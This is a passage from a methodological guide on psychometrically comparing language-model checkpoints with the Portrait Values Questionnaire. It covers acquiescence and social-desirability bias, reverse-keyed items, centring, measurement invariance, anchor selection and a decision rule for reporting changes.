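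Averaging over many items removes the noise. The mean of the forward items is then θ + b, and the mean of the reverse items, before any recoding, is 2m − θ + b. Half the difference between the two means gives the trait, and half their sum gives the bias:

θ̂ = m + ½(forward mean − reverse mean)

b̂ = ½(forward mean + reverse mean) − m

On the six-point PVQ scale, m is 3.5. The table applies the two formulas to a hypothetical update, and the last row shows the results a real change in the trait would have produced.

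| | Forward mean | Reverse mean | Trait estimate | Bias estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A | 4.5 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 0.2 |
| Checkpoint B | 4.9 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 0.6 |
| B, if the trait had changed instead | 4.9 | 2.5 | 4.7 | 0.2 |

The forward items rise by 0.4 in both versions of checkpoint B, so a questionnaire without reverse-keyed items could not distinguish the two versions. In a persona design, the analyst would calculate both estimates for each persona under each checkpoint, then average the changes across personas.

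The PVQ's scale has more points on the "like me" side, so its midpoint of 3.5 is not a neutral answer. A bias of 0.2 at one checkpoint could come from the labels alone. Changes between checkpoints are safer to interpret because m cancels out when the analyst subtracts one estimate from the other.

The formulas also require the bias to affect both kinds of item equally. Suppose the forward mean stays at 4.5 and only the reverse mean rises, from 2.9 to 3.3. The trait estimate falls to 4.1 and the bias estimate rises to 0.4, although the new checkpoint might just handle negated sentences differently. The formulas split any change confined to one kind of item evenly between trait and bias, so a report should give the forward and reverse means as well as the estimates.

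### What Meyer and colleagues found in 56 models

Meyer and colleagues applied the equation to 46 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and ten proprietary models, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude. Each model answered a 300-item Big Five inventory, one item per conversation. They compared the models with 20,993 people who had taken the same inventory. About half the items for each trait are reverse-keyed.

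The first test was the correlation between forward and reverse means across respondents. If trait and bias are independent, the covariance of the two means is

Cov(forward mean, reverse mean) = Var(b) − Var(θ)

The correlation between scores on the forward and reverse items is negative when respondents differ mainly in the trait, because those who score high on the forward items score low on the reverse items, and positive when they differ mainly in response bias. In people, the correlation ranged from −0.69 for agreeableness to −0.82 for neuroticism. In the models, it ranged from +0.61 for agreeableness to +0.81 for extraversion.

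With enough items, bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the variance between respondents, where ρ is this correlation. That is 81–90% for the models and 9–16% for people. Five models gave the same number for every item, but excluding them only lowered the models' correlations to between +0.55 and +0.74.

A second test covered 29 scales and tasks, 24 of them on risk-taking. The models' answers appeared less consistent the more evenly a scale was balanced between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. The correlation between the proportion of reverse-keyed items and the average correlation between items was −0.95 in the models and −0.41 in people. On scales with few or no reverse-keyed items, Cronbach's alpha for the models was between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced scales, the items barely correlated, and alpha fell to −0.52 for one task.

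The equation explains this pattern. After the usual recoding of reverse-keyed items, bias raises the covariance between items with the same keying and lowers it between items with opposite keying. On a scale with five items of each kind, 20 pairs have the same keying and 25 have opposite keying, so the average covariance is Var(θ) − Var(b)/9. If respondents hardly differ in the trait, this average is slightly negative. On a scale with only forward items, the average covariance is Var(θ) + Var(b), so a strong bias looks like excellent reliability.

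Meyer and colleagues also checked whether the models were just misreading negations. Dropping the reverse-keyed items that contained a negation changed the forward–reverse correlations by less than 0.1. The link between keying and consistency also remained when they reversed the response scale for all items, showed earlier items in the context, or read answer probabilities directly.

More capable models showed somewhat less bias. On the scales where both keyings could be compared, the average bias of the proprietary models was about half that of the open ones, but still more than twice that of the average human respondent. Among the open models, bias fell only weakly with size, and the trend was not significant for any of the five traits.

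These results show that response bias can dominate differences between models, but they do not show how much of a change after an update comes from bias. The study did not compare checkpoints before and after an update, and two checkpoints of one model could have nearly the same bias even if bias varies widely between developers. Each model was also a single respondent in its default state, with one set of answers at temperature zero. Personas add differences in the trait, so bias should account for a smaller share of the variation in a persona design.

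The study covered personality and risk, not values. Bias was larger on the risk measures than on the personality inventory, and Meyer and colleagues suggest this may be because the training data contains more about personality tests. The PVQ is also well known, so its bias might be closer to the personality inventory's, but this needs testing.

### Which direction the bias takes

In the study of 56 models, some leaned towards agreement and others towards disagreement, so an analyst cannot assume that a fall in ratings reflects a change in values. This variation is also why Meyer and colleagues doubt that training models to please users explains the bias.

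Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for a human-like tendency to agree and reported a tendency to answer "no" instead. He gave five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, classification tasks on legal texts. A neutral prompt offered two options, such as "valid" and "void". Other prompts asked about the first option only, such as whether the clause is valid, or whether the model agrees or disagrees that it is. In English, asking directly whether the first option applied produced 31% to 203% more answers equivalent to the second option than the neutral prompt did. Results in German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

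The evidence that models tend to answer "no" regardless of its meaning is weaker than the headline result suggests. Under the neutral prompt in English, GPT-4o chose the first option 2,129 times and the second 1,265 times. When asked whether it disagreed with the first option, it answered "no" 1,476 times. Braun compares this with the 1,265 choices of the second option and counts it as an increase. But "no" here means choosing the first option, so a consistent model would have answered "no" 2,129 times. By that standard, all five models answered "no" too rarely in this condition.

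A tendency to reject whatever the question proposes would explain the counts at least as well. The counts could also reflect a preference for the first option in the neutral prompt, which would make every other condition look negative by comparison. Braun used only one prompt per condition, so these explanations are hard to tell apart.

More recent evidence suggests that this bias has no universal direction. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others towards "no", including current instruction-tuned and reasoning models. An update could therefore move the bias either way, raising all the scores on a questionnaire without reverse-keyed items, or lowering them and hiding a real increase.

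### Adding reverse-keyed or unrelated items to the PVQ

An analyst who wants to use the PVQ has to write reverse-keyed portraits. The circular structure of Schwartz's values makes this difficult, because a portrait of the opposite trait can measure a different value. For example, a portrait of someone who wants to stay safe reverses "She likes to take risks" but measures security, and a persona may care about both excitement and safety. A better reversal denies the importance of the original value, as in "Having adventures matters little to her."

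The extended questionnaire is a new instrument, so its structure needs checking again. Reverse-keyed items often form a separate factor, as in Peereboom and colleagues' study. The analyst also has to keep forward and reverse-keyed items balanced when removing weak ones. Contreras began with about half of his items reverse-keyed, but two of his five final scales, boldness and verbosity, kept so few reverse-keyed items that he advises treating both scales as forward-only. On his final questionnaire, forward and reverse items for the same factor differed by at most 0.22 points on a five-point scale, which suggests that balanced items written for language models can work reasonably well.

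A study may not need to double the PVQ40 to 80 items. One reversed portrait for each of the ten values, paired with an original of similar strength, would give a rough estimate of the overall bias. This assumes the bias is about the same for all values, which the analyst can check by comparing the ten pairs.

As another check, the analyst could add portraits on unrelated subjects, such as people who prefer tea to coffee, sleep late or enjoy crosswords, with the same format and answer scale. There is no obvious reason for an update to raise the average rating of several dozen such portraits. If that average rises by 0.4, a similar rise in the value items probably comes from the same change in answering habits. The format should match closely because Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was more stable within a questionnaire than between questionnaires and behavioural tasks.

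### What centring removes and what it leaves

Most researchers who use the PVQ deal with response bias by centring each respondent's scores on their own average rating. Schwartz argues that tradeoffs between values influence behaviour, so researchers should measure how important each value is relative to the others. Centring completely removes a uniform shift in ratings, because the respondent's average shifts by the same amount.

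Centring also removes any real change common to all the values. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, found that respondents' average ratings in six samples correlated at 0.98 or higher with the first principal component of the ten value scores. This component accounted for 27% to 46% of the variance, so centring discards a large part of the data.

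Centring may discard meaningful information. In a European survey of 54,673 adults, people with higher average ratings were more likely to say they had a sense of direction in life (r = 0.22). Borg and Bardi suggest that such people may be more guided by values in general. Centring also reduced the correlation between self-direction and a sense of direction from 0.23 to 0.11. Rudnev (2021) argues in *Caveats of non-ipsatization of basic values* that the decision to centre is tied to how researchers define values. The overall level matters if a respondent can hold all values more strongly, but not if values are priorities.

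For two checkpoints, centred scores can support the claim that stimulation rose relative to the other values. They cannot show whether the new checkpoint places more importance on values overall or just gives higher ratings. The alternative in *Two Short Measures of Values (TIVI and TwIVI)*, using the average rating as a covariate, has the same limitation. This method gave nearly the same correlations as centring in Borg and Bardi's data.

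Centring also fails to remove an uneven shift, which is likely when some ratings are near the top of the scale. Suppose checkpoint A rates three values, including benevolence, at 5.8 on average and the other seven, including power, at 4.0, with equally many items for each value. The update adds 0.6 to every answer, up to the maximum of 6. The three high values can rise by only 0.2, while the others rise by 0.6, so the average across all ten rises by 0.48. After centring, the three high values appear to fall by 0.28 and the others to rise by 0.12. An analyst might then conclude that benevolence had lost importance relative to power, although only the answering habit changed.

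### Why centred ratings do not fit an ordinary factor model

Invariance tests need raw ratings, not centred ones. The PVQ-RR manual, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data (instructions for the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire)* (2016), likewise distinguishes analyses that should use centring from those that should not. Centred ratings have a singular covariance matrix, as mentioned earlier. Dropping one item would solve that problem, but two others would remain.

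They become visible when the analyst subtracts the average of all items from the item equation:

xᵢ − x̄ = (τᵢ − τ̄) + (λᵢξ − average of λξ over all items) + (εᵢ − ε̄)

Each item on the right has its own value factor ξ, so the average in the second bracket includes the factors for all ten values. A centred stimulation item therefore depends on security, benevolence and every other value, whereas the usual model links it only to stimulation. The average residual ε̄ also appears in every centred item, so the residuals are correlated even if they were independent before centring.

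Centring also spreads a change in one item across the questionnaire. If the intercept of one PVQ40 item rises by 0.8, its centred rating rises by 0.78 and the other 39 each fall by 0.02. The effect is small with one item, but if several change in the same direction, unchanged items will appear to have changed too.

### Method factors, balanced labels and forced choice

A method factor keeps the raw ratings and includes the bias in the model:

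x = τ + λξ + b + ε

The bias b has a loading of 1 on every item, whichever value the item measures. Strack and Dobewall applied this kind of model to the 21 value items of the European Social Survey, using 98 samples from 33 countries. They divided the variance into an acquiescence part and two axes of Schwartz's circle, one running from growth to protection and the other from social to personal focus.

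A method factor can separate bias from values in the covariances of an ordinary PVQ, because bias makes items for unrelated values covary. If all loadings equal 1, an item's mean changes by Δκ + Δb, where Δκ is the change in the mean of the item's value factor and Δb is the change in average bias. If every item rises by 0.4, bias may have risen by 0.4, all ten factor means may have risen by 0.4, or the rise may be split between them. Separating bias from values in the means therefore requires an extra assumption, for example that the ten factor means do not change on average, which is essentially what centring assumes.

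Reverse-keyed items solve this, because their means change by −Δκ + Δb. The statistical model is still hard to estimate, and a similar one never converged for the language models Sühr and colleagues tested.

Meyer and colleagues propose a method that takes less work than rewriting items, though they describe it as untested. The analyst keeps the wording of the items and reverses the answer scale for half of them, so that 1 means "very much like me" and 6 means "not like me at all". A preference for high numbers then raises the scores on one half and lowers them on the other. Reversing the scale for all items would not help, because the preference would still shift every score in the same direction.

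Balanced labels can separate a change in values only from a change in preference for a number or a position. If the new checkpoint is more inclined to choose "very much like me" wherever that label appears, scores rise on both halves of the items, just as they would if the value had become more important. Alternating which half has reversed labels from one persona to the next would keep differences between items from affecting the comparison.

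In a forced-choice format, the respondent picks which of two portraits is more like it, so a tendency to give high ratings can't affect the answers, but the order of the portraits still can. Suppose checkpoint A chooses a stimulation portrait over a security portrait 70% of the time when the stimulation portrait comes first and 50% when it comes second. For checkpoint B, the figures are 80% and 40%. Both checkpoints choose stimulation 60% of the time on average, but an analyst who only presented the stimulation portrait first would report a ten-point rise. Each pair therefore has to appear in both orders. Like centred scores, forced choices show only relative priorities.

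| Method | Corrects a preference for high numbers or a position? | Corrects agreement with any statement? | Can show a real rise in every value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse-keyed items | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Centring | Only if the shift is even | Only if the shift is even | No |
| Method factor, original PVQ items | Only with an extra assumption about the means | Only with an extra assumption about the means | No |
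| Balanced label direction | Yes, in principle | No | Yes, if agreement is stable |
| Forced choice in both orders | Yes | Mostly | No |

For open models, researchers may also be able to estimate the bias directly. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* describes a method by Zhao and colleagues (2021), who gave a model an input without content, recorded the probability of each answer, and divided the model's probabilities for real questions by those values. An equivalent input for the PVQ would be a portrait with a blank description. Zhao and colleagues worked on classification, so the correction may not carry over to ratings.

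### Social desirability

Reverse keying does not correct for social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. A respondent with this tendency agrees with "It is important to her to help people" and disagrees with "Helping people matters little to her." The forward mean rises and the reverse mean falls, so the formulas count this as a change in the trait. Centring does not help much either, since benevolence is more socially desirable than power and benevolence scores will rise relative to power scores.

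Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, measured this tendency by giving models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of different sizes, starting a new conversation for each batch. When the batch size rose from 1 to 20, GPT-4's scores moved in the desirable direction by an average of 0.82 points on a five-point scale, or 1.2 human standard deviations. Its neuroticism score, for example, fell from 2.87 to 2.02. Telling the model it was taking a personality survey, even with only one question in the prompt, had about the same effect as asking five questions at once.

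Reverse-keying every item in the questionnaire reduced the shift by about half, and Salecha and colleagues conclude that acquiescence cannot account for all of it. The models tested are now several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but among them, newer and larger models tended to show larger shifts. Going from one item per prompt to ten shifted Llama 2's scores by 0.12 points and Llama 3's by 0.67. A researcher comparing those two models on a full questionnaire could have mistaken part of that difference for a difference in personality.

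The same manipulation can be used to check an update. The analyst gives both checkpoints the value items one at a time, once without explanation and once with a sentence saying they belong to a values questionnaire. Suppose benevolence rises by 0.1 between checkpoints without the sentence and by 0.5 with it. Most of the larger rise then comes from how the new checkpoint responds to being told about the questionnaire. Equal rises would be less informative, because the new checkpoint may recognise PVQ items without being told, or its developer may have trained it to describe itself as kind in every context. Distinguishing either possibility from a change in what the model does requires evidence from its behaviour.

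## Finding the items that changed and deciding what can still be compared

A failed scalar test shows that at least one item changed relative to the others, but not which one. A comparison may still be possible. In the worked example, three of the four self-direction items worked the same way under both checkpoints, and those three are enough to estimate the change in the factor. Psychometricians call it partial invariance when most items keep equal parameters and a few identified items differ. The changed items are hard to identify because an analyst can judge an item only against other items, which may have changed too.

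### Searching for the changed items

Factor analysis software reports a modification index for every equality constraint in the scalar model. The index estimates how much chi-square would fall if the analyst removed only that constraint, and a fall of more than 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The analyst frees the intercept with the largest index, refits the model and repeats this until the fit is acceptable. If the metric test failed, the analyst starts with the loadings.

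In the worked example, freeing the intercept of item 4 removes the misfit. The other three items rose by 0.20, 0.18 and 0.16, exactly 0.2 times their loadings, so the model estimates the correct factor change of 0.2 and attributes the remaining 0.80 of item 4's rise to its intercept. With 200 personas and the same noise assumptions as before, estimating the factor change without item 4 increases its standard error only from 0.033 to 0.036.

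Tests for differential item functioning (DIF) examine one item at a time. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) reviews the main tests, of which logistic regression is probably the easiest to adapt to checkpoints. The analyst predicts an item's rating from the score on the remaining items, then adds the checkpoint as a predictor, and finally adds the product of the score and the checkpoint. A checkpoint effect means that the item shifted by the same amount at every level of the value, which corresponds to a changed intercept. If the product has an effect, the shift depends on the level, as it would with a changed loading. PVQ ratings need ordinal logistic regression, with standard errors that account for each persona answering twice.

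The score on the remaining items is a noisy substitute for the latent variable. If the latent variable rose by 0.2, matching personas on three items like those in the example would leave a false shift of about 0.05 in a fourth item that had not changed. A larger real change would leave a larger false shift. Models that estimate the latent variable directly avoid this error.

Both kinds of search can also flag items that did not change. Suppose the analyst tests each of the four items against the other three. Item 4 appears to have risen by 0.80, which is correct. But the reference sets for items 1, 2 and 3 all include item 4, so these items appear to have fallen by 0.32, 0.26 and 0.22. With 200 personas, all four changes would probably be significant. The analyst should therefore free only the item with the largest change and then test the rest again. Once item 4 is out of the reference set,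 the other apparent changes disappear.

### Chance findings

An analyst who tests the intercepts of all 40 PVQ40 items at the 5% level should expect two false alarms if no intercept changed. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction, limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items.

The correction does not account for the search. After removing suspicious items step by step, an analyst usually tests the rest as if they had been reliable anchors from the start. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) warns that the outcome may depend on the initial set of anchors and the direction of the search, and later tests may produce more false alarms than their significance level implies.

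Because personas are easy to generate, the analyst can search for changed items in one half of them, then use the other half to test those items and estimate the factor change. An item flagged by chance in the first half will rarely reach significance in the second. The split does not protect against a poor choice of anchors, though, because both halves answer the same items and the same error would appear in both.

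### Why the choice of anchors is an assumption

An anchor item is one that the analyst assumes to be unchanged and uses to put both checkpoints on one scale. Freeing item 4 made items 1 to 3 the anchors. If the analyst had instead used item 4 as the only anchor, its rise of 0.98 divided by its loading of 0.9 would give a factor change of 1.09. Items 1 to 3 should then have risen by 1.09, 0.98 and 0.87. They rose by much less, so the analyst would conclude that their intercepts had fallen by 0.89, 0.80 and 0.71.

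This account reproduces the average of every item just as well as the first one. In general, an analyst can add any number c to the factor change and compensate in the intercepts:

Δκ* = Δκ + c and Δτᵢ* = Δτᵢ − cλᵢ

Each item's predicted rise, λᵢΔκ + Δτᵢ, is the same for every value of c, so no amount of data can show which value is correct. The table compares the two accounts with a third, in which the intercept changes add up to zero.

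| Factor change | Intercept changes, items 1 to 4 | Items changed | Sum of absolute changes | Sum of squared changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0, 0, 0, +0.80 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 0.42 | −0.22, −0.20, −0.18, +0.60 | 4 | 1.20 | 0.48 |
| 1.09 | −0.89, −0.80, −0.71, 0 | 3 | 2.40 | 1.94 |

Wallin and Huang show the same reversal with five yes/no items, of which three are unchanged and two have shifted by 0.6 and 0.8 units. If an analyst anchors on the item that shifted by 0.8, the three unchanged items appear to have fallen by 0.8 and the group average appears to have risen by 0.8. This account of what changed and the original one imply the same distribution of answers.

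Only comparisons between items can be made without an anchor. Dividing each item's rise by its loading gives 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 and 1.09, so item 4 moved differently from the other three. The data do not establish whether the intercept changed for item 4 or for the other three, which would still agree if their intercepts had all shifted in proportion to their loadings.

A preference for explanations in which few items changed favours the first account. *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items* (2023) describes the search for changed items without known anchors as ill-posed unless the analyst adds an assumption, and considers it reasonable to assume that few items changed. This assumption is plausible if the new training data happen to bear on the wording of one portrait, but less plausible if the developer trained the model to present itself as less independent, which could affect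 several self-direction items at once. If most of them changed, an analyst who assumed that few had would free the one item that still worked as before.

With four items, two such changes are enough to leave no majority for choosing the anchors, as would happen if the ratios were 0.2, 0.2, 1.1 and 1.1. Evidence from outside the questionnaire, such as answers to reworded items, can help to choose them.

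Using a single anchor reduces the risk of including a changed item but makes the estimate less precise. In the example, anchoring on item 1 alone would raise the standard error from 0.036 to 0.050. The analyst would also have no way to tell if item 1 had changed.

### Alignment and approximate invariance

Two other methods need no named anchors but still rely on an assumption about how the items changed. Asparouhov and Muthén introduced alignment in 2014 for comparing many groups. The analyst fits the configural model, in which every loading and intercept is free, and then looks for the factor means and variances that make the remaining differences between item parameters as simple as possible. The fit does not change, because the analyst is only choosing among equivalent accounts like those in the table.

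Alignment measures simplicity with a loss function, roughly the sum of the square roots of the differences, so one large difference adds less to the loss than several moderate ones. The loss is 0.89 for the first account in the table, 2.11 for the second and 2.68 for the third, so alignment would give a factor change close to 0.2. Alignment therefore favors much the same kind of account as partial invariance and fails in the same situations. Its standard version also treats the groups as independent samples, which would lose the benefit of pairing personas.

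Approximate Bayesian invariance assumes that every item changed a little. The analyst gives each intercept change a normal prior centred on zero, often with a small variance such as 0.01, so about 95% of changes are expected to lie within 0.2 points. A normal prior penalises squared changes, so it favours the second account in the worked example. With plenty of data and no prior preference about the factor change, the estimated factor change would be about 0.42, the same as the compromise from the scalar model that did not fit.

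The normal prior works better when small changes go in both directions. Suppose the factor again rises by 0.2, but the four intercepts change by +0.1, −0.1, +0.1 and −0.1. The items then rise by 0.30, 0.08, 0.26 and 0.08, and the least-squares estimate is exactly 0.2. A search for the fewest changed items would use items 2 and 4 as anchors, because they give the same estimate of the factor change, but that estimate is only 0.09.

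An analyst can rarely tell from four items which pattern applies, but running both methods and comparing the results takes little effort. If the methods give similar factor changes, the choice between them hardly matters. When the results differ as much as 0.2 and 0.42, the report should include both figures and explain why the analyst prefers one.

### Stating the bias in scale points

With thousands of personas, a test will flag items whose change is too small to matter. A report should therefore state how far the changed items moved the result, preferably in points on the answer scale. In the worked example, the changed intercept accounts for 0.20 of the 0.38-point rise in the raw score. The factor mean estimate is 0.42 with all items constrained and 0.20 with item 4 free, so the changed item moved that estimate by 0.22.

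If a loading changed, the bias depends on a persona's level of the value. Suppose an item's loading rises from 0.9 to 1.1 while its intercept stays the same. A persona two standard deviations above the average would rate the item 0.28 points higher than before, and a persona two standard deviations below would rate it 0.28 points lower. These shifts nearly cancel across personas whose average is near zero, so the item would distort comparisons between individual personas much more than the comparison of averages.

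Psychologists often standardise such figures. The index d_MACS, for example, divides the typical difference in expected answers by the item's standard deviation, which would give 0.84 for item 4. This is a poor choice for personas because the standard deviation depends on how varied they are. A more diverse set of personas would lower the index even if the item had shifted just as far.

The choice of items can also add uncertainty to the estimated factor change, which educational testers call linking error. Leaving out each item in turn and estimating the change from the other three gives 0.52, 0.49, 0.47 and 0.20. A jackknife calculation based on the spread of these four estimates gives a linking error of 0.22, nearly seven times the sampling error of 0.033. Reporting the change as 0.42 with a standard error of 0.033 would therefore greatly overstate the precision of the estimate.

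### An example with models as respondents

DIF analysis works with language models as respondents, at least on tests of ability. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave 102 open models MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems in English and ten translations. The languages are comparable to checkpoints here, because the same models answered the same items in each language. In their statistical model, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the language model's ability and the item's difficulty.

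To find anchors, they ranked the items by difficulty in each language and chose the 63 items whose ranks varied least. They used these anchors to put each language on the same scale as English, then tested whether the other 187 items differed in difficulty from their English versions, applying the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. On average, 48.3% of the tested items differed significantly, ranging from 34% in the least affected language to 63% in Swahili and Telugu. The average shift was 1.14 logits, enough to move a 50% chance of a correct answer to about 76%.

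The share would be lower across the whole benchmark, because the tested items were the least stable three quarters. If none of the anchors had changed, 48.3% of the tested items would be about 36% of all 250 problems. The analysis also used the same answers to choose its anchors and to test the other items. Stable ranks do not guarantee stable difficulty either, because a large group of items could all become harder by the same amount and keep their order.

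The study can't be used to estimate how many value items an update would affect, because it measured ability, where every item has a correct answer, and because translation changes the text of each item while an update does not. It does show how much variation a single average can hide. Dhar and colleagues attribute the instability to particular items rather than whole languages, and suggest retranslating or removing those items.

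### What a comparison loses when items drop out

When the analyst frees an item, it no longer contributes to the comparison of factor means. This is appropriate if the change has nothing to do with the value, for example if a word has a different sense in the new training data. But suppose item 4 describes someone who likes to make her own decisions, and the update made the model care more about making its own decisions without making it more curious or creative. Making one's own decisions is part of self-direction, so an estimate from the other three items would leave out most of the change.

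Statistics alone cannot distinguish the two cases, so the analyst has to read the item, give a reason for excluding it, and report its change separately. It also helps to name the subset of items being compared, because the data support a claim about "self-direction, measured by three items about creativity, curiosity and self-reliance" rather than the broader claim about "self-direction".

Setting aside the items that changed can leave a scale with very few items to compare. *Two-sided receptivity to conversational AI agents in online dating* (Leshchikova, Kuskova and colleagues, 2026) compared the English and Russian forms of a seven-item survey. Four items measure willingness to use one's own AI agent, and three measure reactions to other people's agents. Tests flagged two of those three, and the researchers advised users to let the flagged items' parameters differ between languages or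 to compare only the other five items. Either way, a comparison of reactions to other people's agents depends on a single item. The Russian form of that item has an answer option that the English form lacks. The test did not flag it, but only 232 people had completed the English form, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

By a common convention, factor means can be compared if at least two items have equal loadings and intercepts. Two items are too few for comparing checkpoints. In the earlier example with small changes in both directions, two items agreed perfectly but still led to the wrong conclusion. Three unchanged items that form a majority are a more reasonable minimum, though this too is a judgment.

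An analyst comparing a series of updates should use the same subset of items throughout, even if some of the excluded items are usable for individual steps. If the comparison of checkpoints A and B uses items 1 to 3, and the comparison of B and C uses items 2 to 4, the two changes do not add up to the change from A to C.

### How human value surveys fare

Questionnaires for people rarely reach full scalar invariance across many countries. In *Bringing Values Back In* (2008), Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz tested the 21 PVQ items of the European Social Survey in 20 countries and had to merge neighbouring values, which left seven instead of ten. The loadings were similar enough to compare how values relate to other variables, but the intercepts were not similar enough to compare national averages. For the newer PVQ-RR, Schwartz and Cieciuch found configural and metric invariance for almost all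 values across their 49 cultural groups, but comparing averages also requires scalar invariance.

The invariance of emancipative values, a World Values Survey index of support for freedom of choice and equality, is more contested. Sokolov concluded in *The Index of Emancipative Values* (2018) that the index is not invariant across countries. In *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?* (2016), Rudnev recalls that his models of a related index, self-expression values, did not converge, which he attributes to too much non-invariance.

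These studies compare countries, languages and cultures, which probably differ more than two checkpoints of one model. Comparisons of the same people over time are closer to a model update, but the European Social Survey does not provide them because it interviews new people in each round. The broadest evidence comes from *Fitting RI-CLPM Is Not Enough*, which reviews 186 articles and covers psychological questionnaires in general. Only 16.4% of 597 applicable variables reached scalar invariance.

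That figure reflects missing reports more than failed tests, since most of the variables had no reported test. Of the 214 that did, 183 reached metric invariance and 98 (46%) reached scalar invariance. Even 46% may be too high, since researchers whose tests failed may have been less likely to report them. Only seven variables had partial invariance, which suggests that few researchers look for a usable subset of items.

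The review treats scalar invariance, or well-justified partial invariance, as a benchmark rather than a requirement for comparison. A comparison without it needs some other justification and more cautious wording. The same standard suits comparisons between model checkpoints. Requiring full scalar invariance from a model would be stricter than what most human research achieves, but that doesn't justify skipping the test, because it is much easier to collect enough answers from a model than from people.

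### The dispute over whether non-invariance matters

Some researchers think such tests deserve much less weight. In *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, Welzel and Inglehart (2015) argued that an index can be strongly related to other variables across countries even if its items do not correlate with one another among individuals. They proposed judging an index by these external relationships rather than by the coherence of its items. In a reply that Rudnev published in *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (2016), Welzel added that tests of coherence lead researchers to discard measures with meaningful and powerful correlates.

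In *Non-invariance?*, Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) traced much of the non-invariance between countries to the limit that a scale's fixed ends place on variance. On a six-point scale, answers with an average of m cannot have a variance above (m − 1)(6 − m), which is 6.25 for an average of 3.5 but only 0.96 for an average of 5.8. An item's loading therefore usually changes as its average approaches the top of the scale, even when its meaning has not changed.

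This argument applies to language models, which often rate socially desirable portraits close to 6. But the scale's upper limit also distorts the averages. If an item's average rises from 5.6 to 5.9, we can't tell how much further it would have risen on a longer scale. A shift can therefore still distort the comparison even when its cause is harmless.

In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) rejected several of Welzel and colleagues' arguments as conceptually and statistically incorrect. One disagreement is over whether value measures are reflective or formative. In a reflective measure, the value causes the answers, so items for the same value should correlate. In a formative measure, the items define the index, much as a basket of goods defines a price index, and they need not correlate at all. Welzel and colleagues regard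 value measures as formative. Meuleman and colleagues object that Welzel's team does not give enough theoretical reasons for this view or discuss how it makes a measure harder to validate.

This choice affects which number to report after an update. If the four items define self-direction, the whole rise of 0.38 in the raw score is a change in the index, and there is no reason to exclude item 4. The analyst would still have to show that a higher rating on each item means what it did before, but could no longer use the other items as evidence. Researchers who use the PVQ to measure underlying values have already chosen the reflective view.

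The other main disagreement is about whether expected correlations with external variables show that a measure is unbiased. *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, a commentary on the same article, accepts that factor models can mislead when the data violate their assumptions. However, it argues from simulations, survey data and earlier research on response styles that a measure can show all the expected correlations and still be biased. For example, a tendency to give high ratings on two questionnaires will itself make their scores correlate. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) maintained in their reply, *Against the Mainstream*, that non-invariance is an artefact of differences in group averages on scales with fixed ends.

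External links are of limited help when there are only two checkpoints. Welzel and Inglehart's argument relies on correlations across dozens of countries, but an update gives only one difference between two averages. An analyst could check whether that difference matches a change in behaviour. A match would be valuable evidence, but a single match can easily be a coincidence. Most of the available evidence about the instrument therefore comes from the items, so the case for testing them is stronger here than in research on many countries.

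Another fallback is to compare ranks instead of levels. *GYROval* tested 20 models on value dilemmas and retested 11 of them in Russian and at a second temperature. The models' order stayed much the same across roles, topics, languages and temperatures, even when absolute scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale. An analyst could rank both checkpoints against a fixed panel of other models and see whether the rank changes. This removes shifts that affect all models alike, such as those from a new prompt, but not a change in how one updated model answers one item, which would also change its rank.

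### A decision rule

The analyst can combine these considerations in a rule with four outcomes. The rule needs a tolerance, which is the largest bias in the factor change that would not alter the conclusion. The table uses a suggested tolerance of 0.1 scale points. The analyst should set the tolerance, like the other cut-offs, before seeing the new checkpoint's answers.

| Outcome | When it applies | What the report can claim |
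|---|---|---|
| Compare all items | The scalar model passes, or freeing the flagged items changes the estimate by less than 0.1 | The average of the latent variable changed by Δκ |
| Compare a subset | At least three items, and more than half, agree in the second half of the personas, and they still cover the value | The average changed by Δκ on the named items, with the other items reported separately |
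| Report items singly | The configural model fails, fewer than three items agree, or reasonable choices of anchors give conflicting conclusions | Ratings of particular portraits rose or fell across the same personas |
| Make no comparison | The wording or answer scale differs, refusals changed sharply, or most answers are at the end of the scale | Nothing about the direction or size of a change |

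Different values in the same questionnaire can have different outcomes. An analyst might compare all the security items, compare only a subset of the self-direction items, and report each power item separately. In the first two cases, the checks on answering habits from the previous section still apply, because a shift common to all items does not show up in this table.

The worked example falls in the second row. Freeing item 4 changes the estimate by 0.22, which exceeds the tolerance, while the other three items agree. If they also agree in the second half of the personas, the analyst could report that self-direction rose by 0.2 points on three items. The analyst would also report that the fourth item rose by 0.8 points more than expected from the other three, and that the estimated rise would be 0.42 with all four items constrained to be equal.

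## Checking whether the updated model reads an item differently

A changed intercept does not show what caused the change. The rise in the risk-taking portrait from 3.2 to 3.8 could mean that the updated model interprets "taking risks" differently, describes itself differently, or recognizes the questionnaire more often. To tell these explanations apart, the analyst has to change something else, such as the person being rated, the wording, the language or the model itself, and compare the effect on both checkpoints.

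### Anchoring vignettes

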